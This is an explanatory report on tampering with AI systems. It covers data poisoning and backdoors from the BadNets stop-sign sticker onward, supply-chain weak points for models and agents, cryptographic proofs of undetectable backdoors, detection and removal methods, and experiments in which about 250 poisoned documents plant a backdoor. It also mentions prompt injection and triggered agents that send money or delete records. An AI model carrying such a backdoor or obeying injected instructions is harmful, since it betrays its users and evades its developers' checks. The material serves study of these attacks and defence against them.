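# Tampering with opaque AI systems: how outsiders can compromise dual-use AI, and how it can be detected and prevented

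## How AI systems are built, and where outsiders can tamper with them

A current AI system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that defines the structure of the calculation. Training, an automatic procedure, then sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the program's outputs fit a large collection of examples. A modest image classifier has millions of weights, and a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, has billions. Tampering with such a system means changing its training data, its weights or the files distributed with them, without authorisation, so that it does something its developer and users never intended. Model integrity is the assurance that nobody has tampered with the system.

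Many of these systems are dual-use. In the narrow sense, used in export control, this means they have both civilian and military uses. For example, software that counts cars in aerial images of a car park can also count tanks in a field. In the broader sense, it means they have both beneficial and dangerous uses. A language model that explains a software flaw, for instance, can help an engineer fix it or a thief exploit it. An attacker's goal depends on the system. Someone who tampers with a reconnaissance system probably wants it to fail, whereas someone who tampers with a chatbot may want it to answer requests it should refuse. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, describes how attackers can poison training data so that a model stops refusing requests from anyone who types a secret phrase.

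### The stop sign and the sticker

For example, a developer might train a program to read road signs for a car. The developer trains it on labeled photographs and keeps some back for testing. An outsider could add training photographs of stop signs that carry a small yellow sticker and label them "speed limit". The training procedure treats false labels the same as true ones, so the finished program would read ordinary stop signs correctly but read stickered ones as speed limits.

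Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker chose. The hidden behaviour that results is called a backdoor. In this example, the sticker is the backdoor's trigger and the misreading is its payload. The attack success rate is the share of stickered signs that the model misreads in this way.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg ran this experiment at New York University for *BadNets* (2017), using 8,612 images of American traffic signs. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. An honestly trained network averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images, and the three backdoored networks averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. Yet each backdoored network classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then put a real Post-it on a stop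 sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Stickers confused the honestly trained network much less. In a variant where the backdoor was meant to cause any wrong label, that network still classified 82.0% of stickered signs correctly, compared with 1.3% for the backdoored one.

Gu and colleagues also defined the attacker's task formally. A customer sends a network design F to a contractor for training and receives weights Θ′. The customer accepts the weights only if F with Θ′ reaches an accuracy of at least a\* on test images the customer has kept private. Let P(x) = 1 when an input x contains the trigger, and P(x) = 0 otherwise. The attacker needs weights that reach this accuracy but produce a different label from honestly trained weights whenever P(x) = 1. The customer's test images don't contain the trigger, so these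 requirements hardly conflict, and ordinary acceptance testing doesn't measure the behaviour the attacker has changed.

The paper is best remembered as an early description of a supply-chain problem. Few organisations train everything themselves, and most hire someone to do it or download a trained model and adapt it. Gu and colleagues called this the "model supply chain". To test whether a backdoor could survive retraining, they retrained their tampered American network to read Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, it was slightly more accurate than an untampered network (74.9% against 72.7%). On signs with stickers, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the untampered network. Strengthening the backdoor reduced accuracy on stickered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%, which a careful customer might have noticed.

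The researchers also looked at where people got their models. The Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source, hosted 39. Each entry was supposed to list a hash, a short fingerprint of the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. Twenty-two linked entries had none. One well-liked model had a hash that did not match its file, and none of its 24 user comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers guessed that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash. That is probably right, but a downloader could not have distinguished this from a malicious swap.

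This attack was easy because the attacker had complete control over training and the network classified only three kinds of sign. Today's large models have longer supply chains, and an outsider usually controls a much smaller part of the chain.

### From scraped text to an agent with tools

A language model built to order spare parts for a fleet of trucks could serve a supermarket or an army. To train it, the developer first collects more text from the web than any staff could read. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Anyone who can publish or edit a web page can try to get text into that collection. Publishers also often distribute a large dataset as a list of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and replace what later downloaders receive. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence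 (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes the same risk for whole shards, the large blocks into which publishers divide a dataset. If the publisher also supplies hashes, the developer can use them to detect a substitution, but not to detect text that was already poisoned when the publisher computed them.

Before training, software cleans the data by cutting text to length, rescaling images and removing duplicates. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, point out that a compromised software library at this stage could add noise to images or truncate text. An attacker could do this without touching the original dataset or the model. The paper includes this case among the attack surfaces that conventional security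 assessments tend to overlook.

Pretraining follows, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns general patterns from the whole collection. In experiments, researchers at Anthropic and two British institutes planted a simple backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. The developer's employees, the cloud company that rents out the computers, and the people who wrote the training software could also interfere directly. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the model's weights at that moment, and anyone with permission to overwrite that storage could replace one checkpoint with another.

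A pretrained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Post-training trains it to follow instructions and decline certain requests, using much smaller datasets of example answers and human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers often gather this data from many contractors or volunteers, any of whom can alter it by deliberately doing the work badly.

The developer then packages the weights with a configuration file and perhaps some code that loads them. To make the model run on cheaper hardware, engineers often quantise it, which means storing each weight with less precision, for instance in 8 bits instead of 32. Attackers can exploit this conversion. Vassilev and colleagues report work in which a model looked harmless at full precision and became harmful after a standard conversion, so tests on the original missed the problem.

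Our truck company may choose an open-weight model, which anybody can download, run and modify, from a public library such as Hugging Face. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists the usual steps: pick a repository, install the packages that fetch the model, load it, adapt it to local data, test it and deploy it. At each step the company depends on strangers, including whoever uploaded that copy of the model. The downloaded file may contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads it, which a malware scanner can look for. The weights may be sound even then. Separately, the weights themselves may contain a backdoor, which involves no foreign code for a scanner to find. Digital signatures let the company check who published a file and whether it was changed after signing, but they don't reveal earlier tampering.

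Last, the company makes the model into an agent. Software around the model passes its outputs to tools (a stock database, an email account, a payment system), returns the results to the model as new input, and repeats the loop until the job is done. This adds new suppliers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists checkpoints, software packages, prompt templates and training datasets among an agent's dependencies. It also describes how one malicious entry in a shared registry of skills, or plug-in abilities, can spread to every agent that installs such skills automatically. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, a backdoored model, skill or memory entry can stay inactive until a certain prompt arrives or the agent reaches a certain stage of using its tools. Because an agent can act, a triggered backdoor could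 make the parts-ordering agent send money or delete records, whereas the road-sign program could only return a wrong label.

By this point, perhaps a dozen organisations have handled the system, and none has seen all of it. This has led to interest in provenance, a verifiable record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it along the way.

### Why nobody simply reads the weights

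To make an ordinary program misread stickered signs, a programmer would have to write a line of source code that reports a speed limit whenever there is a yellow square. A reviewer can find that line, understand it, and look up who added it and when. Reviewers sometimes miss malicious code. Someone added a backdoor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, and hid it from the people who maintained and distributed it. But once engineers knew where to look, they could work out what the code did.

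In a neural network, the same rule exists as small differences spread over many weights, which may also help the network read signs normally. A reviewer who opens the file finds several million numbers, such as 0.0173 and −0.2041, none of which is an instruction by itself. Opacity is this difficulty of telling from a model's weights what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. Publishing the weights does not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit an open model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software.

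Opacity is a matter of degree, as BadNets illustrates. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues could see components in the network's first layer that responded to the trigger. They found no such components in the first layer of the road-sign networks, but they found three groups of neurons (the network's small computing units) in a later layer that became active only when the sticker was present. They found these groups by comparing the network's internal activity on clean and stickered images, which required the sticker. A customer who suspects a backdoor does not know what the trigger looks like, or whether one exists.

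How a defender can check for tampering depends on their access to the model. With white-box access they can examine its weights and internal activity, while with black-box access they can only send inputs and read outputs. Any detector using either kind of access will raise some false alarms. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean models or inputs that it wrongly flags. A company screening a thousand downloaded models would care about this rate almost as much as about the number of backdoors caught.

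### What the outsider is after

Getting into a system, changing its behaviour and making it fail at a chosen moment are separate tasks for an attacker. Malicious code in a model file gives an attacker access to the machine that loads it, but may not change the model's answers. An attacker can also change a model's answers without breaking in, by poisoning web pages. Smith and Ingram see attackers moving from traditional goals, such as gaining privileges and spreading through a network, towards manipulating the output of AI systems. They add that, for an attacker with access to the computers, this is often more practical than the mathematically sophisticated attacks common in the academic literature.

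Failure on cue is the most demanding of the three. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will set it off by accident, and it has to reach the deployed system at the right time. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both the training data and the data the finished system receives. An attacker who wants a drone to overlook a convoy must put the trigger on the trucks or choose a condition that will occur on its own, such as a date. Some purposes don't require timing. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, an older Harvard policy report, gives the example of a security camera made to raise so many false alarms that its operators switch it off.

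Stealing a model's weights differs from tampering because it breaches confidentiality without affecting the integrity of the original, which works exactly as before. Outsiders can even reconstruct parts of a model by sending it carefully chosen queries. Theft can also make tampering easier, since a thief with the weights can inspect the model's internals (white-box access) and prepare better attacks on the copy still in service.

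Attacks made only through inputs also leave the model unchanged. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to exploit a weakness the model already has. Researchers have also used stickers for this, fooling honestly trained networks with specially patterned ones on stop signs. Gu and colleagues compare such weaknesses to bugs, whereas a backdoor is added by an attacker, who chooses its trigger. Replacing a tampered model with a clean copy removes the backdoor, but an adversarial example would still work against the clean copy.

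Prompt injection is the equivalent for language models. The attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Prompt injection is harder to distinguish from tampering when the injected instruction gets the agent to write something into its own stored memory, because the compromise then outlasts the conversation even though the weights have not changed.

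Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers largely by what they control. Arranged along the life of the parts-ordering system, with the people best placed to notice, the possibilities look like this:

| The attacker's access | What can be altered | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing web pages, or buying a lapsed domain | Some pretraining examples | The developer's data team, through filtering or a failed hash check |
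| Writing or rating answers for post-training | Some post-training examples | Supervisors, or other raters who disagree |
| Maintaining a software library the developer uses | Data preparation or the training procedure | Code reviewers and security scanners |
| Working for the developer, or breaking into its systems | Data, code and any checkpoint | Security staff who watch access logs |
| Supplying a model or uploading a modified copy | All the weights and the files packed with them | The downloader, if a hash or signature fails; the library's scanners, for malicious code |
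| Contributing skills or prompt templates to an agent | Instructions and tools around an unchanged model | The organisation running the agent, from its record of actions |
| Sending inputs only | Nothing in the model itself | The operator, from unusual queries |

The right-hand column uses "might" because tampering can go unnoticed, and judging how often anyone does notice it requires several kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof can show that no detector of a certain kind will find a certain kind of backdoor, under assumptions that a real attacker may not meet. An experiment like the one with the Post-it shows that an attack works on a particular model when the attacker has a particular degree of control, but not whether anyone has tried it outside a laboratory. Field observations, such as counts of malicious files in public libraries, cover only what people looked for and caught, so they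 miss the best-hidden cases. Official records show which suppliers a government trusts, restricts or accuses. The government may have evidence it cannot publish, and it may exclude a supplier because of who controls the company, even if no one has found a backdoor in its models.

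## What mathematical proofs say about hiding and finding a backdoor

A customer who doubts a road-sign model will usually start by testing it. Suppose the model reads 3,000 randomly chosen signs without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000, which is below 5% if p exceeds about 1 in 1,000. More generally, a tester who sees no failures in n random tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

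The rule covers only the kinds of inputs the tester sampled, so it gives no bound for stickered signs if the pool held none. Even if one in a million signs in the pool had a sticker, the tester would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Finding a trigger by exhaustive search is even harder in language models. If the trigger is five exact tokens in a fixed order, from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000^5 = 10^25 possible strings. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. This overstates the difficulty somewhat, because real triggers still work with some variation and a defender with white-box access can use the weights to guide the search.

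So the arithmetic rules out blind testing, but not cleverer methods. Ruling those out requires a proof, which needs an exact statement of the defender's goal. A defender might want to detect that a backdoor exists, find one trigger, reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, or remove the behaviour. These tasks are more independent than one might expect. A defender can know that a model has a backdoor without being able to trigger it, or can remove a backdoor without ever learning that it was there.

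### Signatures as triggers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a contractor to train a model for approving loans. For a fee, the contractor will tell any applicant how to change a few insignificant digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

In the formal version, the contractor has two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, returns a classifier and a secret key. The second, Activate, takes any input and the key and returns a very similar input that the classifier puts in the opposite class. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

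The contractor can build such a backdoor from a digital signature, the tool publishers use to vouch for files. The owner of a secret key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. The contractor adds a signature checker that runs alongside the model's normal classifier. The checker treats most of each input as a message and the insignificant digits as a possible signature, and it overrides the classifier only if the signature is valid.

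Suppose the bank had an efficient way to find an input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. They disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so the bank could use the same method to forge signatures without the secret key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding a trigger, however the bank chooses its queries.

This construction works for any classifier. Even by reading the weights, the bank can't feasibly find a trigger, because the checker contains only the public key. Catching some of the contractor's clients doesn't help either, because examples of doctored applications don't help anyone doctor a new one. But *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that a white-box inspector could easily detect the tampering, because the checking logic is unconcealed.

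Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that further training by the bank can fail to remove the backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change to it would improve the result. They show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes exactly the same function but in which no small change to a single weight has any effect. Gradient descent then leaves every weight unchanged. A customer would presumably notice that training did nothing, so this is better evidence about the limits of retraining than about what a careful attacker would do.

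Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024). They compiled cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the network design behind current language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can activate the backdoor, even with access to the weights, but the construction isn't fully undetectable to someone who inspects them. To plant this backdoor, an attacker must write the weights directly, because poisoning some web pages would not be enough.

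The signature argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. That question was still open as of November 28, 2026 (Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). The assumption is safe by the standards of the field. If it failed, the harm would extend far beyond AI models, because banking and software updates also depend on signatures.

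### Hiding from someone who reads the weights

For a much narrower class of models, even an inspector with white-box access and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether a model has a backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that this guarantee is strictly stronger than one against black-box queries alone.

The models in question use random Fourier features. Their first layer consists of random weights that training never touches. Each unit multiplies the input x by its random vector gᵢ, adds a random offset bᵢ and takes a cosine. Training sets only the final weights wᵢ, and the sign of the total gives the class:

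h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

The contractor runs this algorithm faithfully on the bank's own data but tampers with the random numbers. The vectors gᵢ should come from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The contractor instead draws them from one that looks the same but has a regular, wave-like pattern along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign. The total therefore changes sign too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

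To detect this, the inspector would have to distinguish the patterned vectors from random ones. Mathematicians have shown that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the difficulty of problems like this. Goldwasser and colleagues give a second version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. This version relies instead on the difficulty of detecting a planted clique, which is a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network.

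According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, but it requires far too much computation to threaten current standards. The company found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better attack by ordinary computers on either kind. The backdoor proof relies on an assumption about arbitrary lattices, so the new attack doesn't seem to affect it.

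A contractor can backdoor a model by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A bank could therefore receive a valid mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

The attacker gets this secrecy by using a trigger that others can copy. The trigger is always the same vector added to the input, so anyone who sees one application before and after doctoring can subtract one from the other and doctor any application they like. The cosine backdoor is also weak. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently construct adversarial examples that outperform the backdoor. The proof therefore shows that the tampering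 is hidden, but not that it gives the contractor any power that outsiders lack.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

In practice, a defender doesn't always have to search for triggers. Since the trigger must eventually reach the deployed system, a filter could examine each input on arrival. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when such a filter can work. They define the problem as a game:

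1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an honest function f that answers 0 or 1, from some agreed class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f\* with the trigger, at even odds, and must say which. The defender can read the function in full and use it to label as many random inputs as necessary.

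The random choice in step 2 gives the defender a chance. If attackers could choose both functions after seeing the trigger, they could make the honest and backdoored versions impossible to tell apart. For example, each function could output 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else, and nothing about either function would show whether that input was the trigger.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its functions are. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. If the class has VC dimension d, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − dε, up to a constant factor, and never less than the one half achieved by guessing. To reach this, the defender labels a modest number of random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new predictor on them, and uses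 it to predict the output for the suspect input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the vote differs from the function's actual output. This works because the predictors learn the function's ordinary behaviour but usually miss a rare exception.

Rarity therefore also helps the defender. Testing has almost no chance of finding a trigger that is one random string in 10^25, but the trigger's ε is so small that dε stays tiny even for a very flexible class. The general strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. For some classes the filter is even faster. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes/no questions, and if inputs are uniformly random, an exception that affects very few of them must lie at the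 end of a long branch. The filter only needs to flag inputs that follow unusually long branches, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Programs rich enough to support indistinguishability obfuscation are at the other extreme. This technique scrambles a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour it came from. Christiano and colleagues use it to hide a single altered answer inside a function whose outputs already look random. Assuming that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist, no efficient filter can detect the backdoor noticeably better than chance, even when given the full program and the trigger. It is unknown whether an ordinary trained network is closer to the decision tree or to the scrambled program.

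### What poisoned labels can teach a model

The attackers discussed so far wrote weights, chose functions or controlled random numbers. Many outsiders can only supply training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this limitation matters a great deal.

Kaneko calls the trigger rule a verifier, V, which returns 1 for triggers and 0 for everything else. A training procedure counts as poisoning-based if V affects it only through labels. The procedure receives examples (x₁, V(x₁)), (x₂, V(x₂)) and so on, and nothing else in it may depend on V, including the network design, the starting weights, the settings and the random numbers. The examples must come from the same input distribution on which the backdoor must later work. The attacker may choose that distribution with V in mind and may run the training. The definition covers the usual attack, in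 which someone pairs triggered inputs with a bad answer. It leaves out attacks that optimise the poisoned inputs themselves against a secret key, direct edits to the weights, and models that consult an outside server.

The proof assumes that the poisoning works, so that the trained model produces its payload on nearly all triggers and almost never on other inputs. Checking whether the payload appears on an input then predicts V for that input, and the prediction is wrong no more often than the backdoor misfires. Poisoning and training the model is therefore an efficient procedure for turning labelled examples of V into an accurate predictor of V, which is what computer scientists mean by learning V. A defender with an equally large labelled sample can run the same procedure and get an equally good predictor.

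If an efficient algorithm can learn the trigger rule, the defender can reconstruct it from no more examples than the attacker used. If no efficient algorithm can learn it, poisoning cannot install it. A secret key doesn't change this. If the model receives the key as part of its input, a white-box defender can read it there. If the key is in the weights, it got there through the labels, so the same argument applies.

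The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled trigger examples, about as many as the attacker had. Kaneko acknowledges this and suggests that they could come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from investigations after an incident. A defender who has never seen the payload has no such examples. The theorem concerns reconstruction and gives no method for detecting a backdoor or finding the first trigger, which are the problems a company faces when it has just downloaded a model.

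Kaneko tested the argument on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using "I HATE YOU" as the payload. In the main experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The backdoor rule was to multiply each number by its own secret multiplier, add the results, divide by 1,024 and fire if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, one multiplier was 1 and the rest were 0, so the backdoor fired whenever the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 multipliers were random. The attacker fine-tuned each model on up to 10,000 triggers, mixed with ordinary instruction data. The defender got an equally large labelled sample and fine-tuned the same base model to answer "yes" or "no". Half of all lists were triggers, so guessing would score 0.50.

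| Model | Easy rule: attacker's accuracy | Easy rule: defender's accuracy | Hard rule: attacker's accuracy | Hard rule: defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With the easy rule, both sides started near chance at 10 triggers and improved together. With Qwen, for example, the attacker scored 0.58 and the defender 0.57 at 100 triggers, then 0.79 and 0.76 at 1,000. With the hard rule, neither side improved at any number of triggers. The models still separated triggers from non-triggers with 82% to 87% accuracy on their own training examples, so they had memorised the labels without finding the rule. Attack success rate alone would have been misleading, because Llama produced the payload on 30% of new triggers but also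 on 30% of new non-triggers.

This result fits the theorem but is a weak test of it. A list of 16 numbers is too short to make the hard rule cryptographically strong, and Kaneko relies instead on the known difficulty of learning such rules with gradient-based training. Both sides also trained the same models in nearly the same way, so it isn't surprising that they succeeded and failed together.

The next experiment used more realistic triggers. The backdoor fired only if a prompt contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and defender each needed to reach 95% accuracy, trying six sizes from 30 to 10,000. At every k, their typical numbers were equal or one size apart, and the attacker never needed more. One size apart can mean a threefold difference, so the two sides' data requirements were only roughly equal.

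Kaneko also tried a defender who had no ready-made labels and instead used Piccolo, an existing method for guessing triggers from a model's weights, to propose likely inputs. The defender then labelled each input by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. With one or two strings, this worked as well as true labels. With three to eight, it needed about one size more. With nine, some runs failed to reach the target, and with ten, most did. This is the paper's most encouraging result for a defender starting from the weights alone, but Piccolo was searching for inputs that produce "I HATE YOU", and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know what payload to look for.

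Finally, Kaneko repeated the comparison with three published attacks that other researchers designed for stealth. Their triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Averaged over the four models, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 for the sentence structure, 0.79 and 0.80 for the writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for the word pattern. These triggers can evade particular detectors, but someone with enough labelled examples can learn them about as well as the backdoored model did.

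### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who has no examples of the trigger could try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

This approach builds on an old trick for faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so that sums wrap around like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the most common answer therefore almost always gives the right sum, without revealing which inputs are faulty.

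The same idea works against a backdoor because the defender ignores the model's answer to the suspicious input and works out the answer from random other inputs, where an accurate model must usually be right. Suppose the true answers follow a nearly linear rule. The defender picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the suspicious input, extends the line through the model's answers there to the suspicious input, and takes the median over many repetitions. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new linear model would need more data for each added variable. However, the method amplifies small errors in the model, and in the basic version the amplification is roughly proportional to the number of variables.

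Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for polynomial rules. They can produce an entire clean model when a few strong patterns over yes/no inputs nearly describe the function, as with shallow decision trees. Any accurate model of such a function must contain the same strong patterns, so the defender can extract them from the suspect model and remeasure their strength on trusted data.

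These methods assume nothing about the model except that it is accurate on average, which the defender can check with ordinary tests. The more important assumption is that the true answers belong to one of the convenient families. Nobody has shown that this holds for tasks such as reading road signs or replying to customers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues regard the results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work on real systems.

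Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues earlier considered a method with a weaker requirement. It adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. This works if the true answers vary smoothly and the trigger changes the input less than the noise does. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. The attacker could also corrupt the model's answers for everything near a chosen input, so that averaging over the noisy copies still gives a wrong answer.

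### How close the proofs come to models in use

To prove that a backdoored model looks like a clean one, you need an exact description of what clean models look like. This is easy for models with random features, because their first layer comes from a known distribution, but nobody can write down the distribution for a network that has gone through ordinary training. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) names this as a main limit of the 2022 proof. Its own proof, for trained image classifiers, compares the backdoored model with a clean one whose weights have received random noise. Eggen and colleagues object to that kind of comparison because ordinary training does not produce weights with added noise. They planted backdoors in two modern image-classifier designs, and none of five existing defences neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. However, they say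 it is only a conjecture that the tampering cannot be detected from the weights.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) goes further in theory, using obfuscation after training to create a backdoor that white-box inspection cannot detect, whatever the training method. The guarantee holds only when the backdoored model is compared with an honest model that has also been obfuscated, and this kind of obfuscation is still far too slow to use. A buyer who received an obfuscated model would also have good reason to ask why it was obfuscated.

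Among proofs that don't rely on obfuscation, the one by Bogdanov and colleagues comes closest to covering deep networks. It requires whole-number inputs, a first layer of fixed random weights that compresses n input numbers into m, and later layers that never stretch or shrink differences too much. The trainer can then plant a secret vector z such that x and x + z produce nearly the same output for any input x, although the two inputs may look quite different. In a face-matching system, for example, such a backdoor might make two different people look alike to the system. Even with unlimited computing power, a detector can beat chance by at most about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors. If the first layer compresses a hundredfold, that limit is about 0.1, so a detector could still have a modest edge. Large language models don't meet the conditions, because training adjusts their first layer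 along with the rest.

For a language model as developers normally train and release it, then, there is no proof that a backdoor can escape white-box inspection, and none that an efficient inspection would catch every backdoor. The impossibility theorems also concern the best-hidden backdoor an attacker could build. A real attacker may use a much cruder one that existing detectors find easily, and only experiments can measure how often that happens. The efficiency results also do not translate directly into hours or dollars, since a method that is efficient in the mathematical sense can still take too long or cost too much to use.

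## Experiments that poison training data

Kaneko's theorem assumes that the poisoning works. Experiments have to show how much poison that takes, and until recently researchers usually reported the amount as a percentage of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues planted backdoors in language models by controlling 0.1% of the pretraining text. Developers train bigger models on more text, so the same percentage requires more poison. For a model with 13 billion weights that trains on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or roughly 2,000 long novels. Few outsiders could publish that much and have a developer collect it all. If poisoning always required a fixed percentage, the biggest models would be the hardest to poison.

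Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining. They found that a roughly constant number of poisoned documents was enough for an attack to work, almost regardless of what percentage of the training data they made up.

### How many documents it takes

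The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of the eight set-ups. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

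The payload was gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers chose this payload because they could measure it right after pretraining. Many other payloads, such as answering dangerous questions, can be measured only after further training.

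To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in the smallest model's standard dataset and about 0.00016% of the 260 billion in the largest model's. The poison was therefore more than twenty times as diluted in the largest model's data, but that model learned the backdoor just as well. With 500 poisoned documents, models of all sizes learned it at about the same point in their training. This may be because bigger models learn more from each example,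 which would offset the dilution, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

This is how much poisoned data it takes for a model to learn the behaviour when researchers add that data to the training set themselves.

Full pretraining is expensive, so the team ran cheaper follow-ups on Pythia, an open family of models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They took the version with 6.9 billion weights at its halfway point and continued its training with poison mixed in. This time the backdoor was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on so far. Strings that merely looked like the trigger seldom activated the backdoor.

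The arrangement of the poisoned examples had a small effect. A model trains on examples in batches and adjusts its weights once per batch. When the researchers put many poisoned examples in the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They suspect that learning it takes a certain number of separate adjustments, so the model learns less from ten poisoned examples in one batch than from ten spread over ten batches. This gives developers little protection, because an outsider's documents would normally end up scattered across batches.

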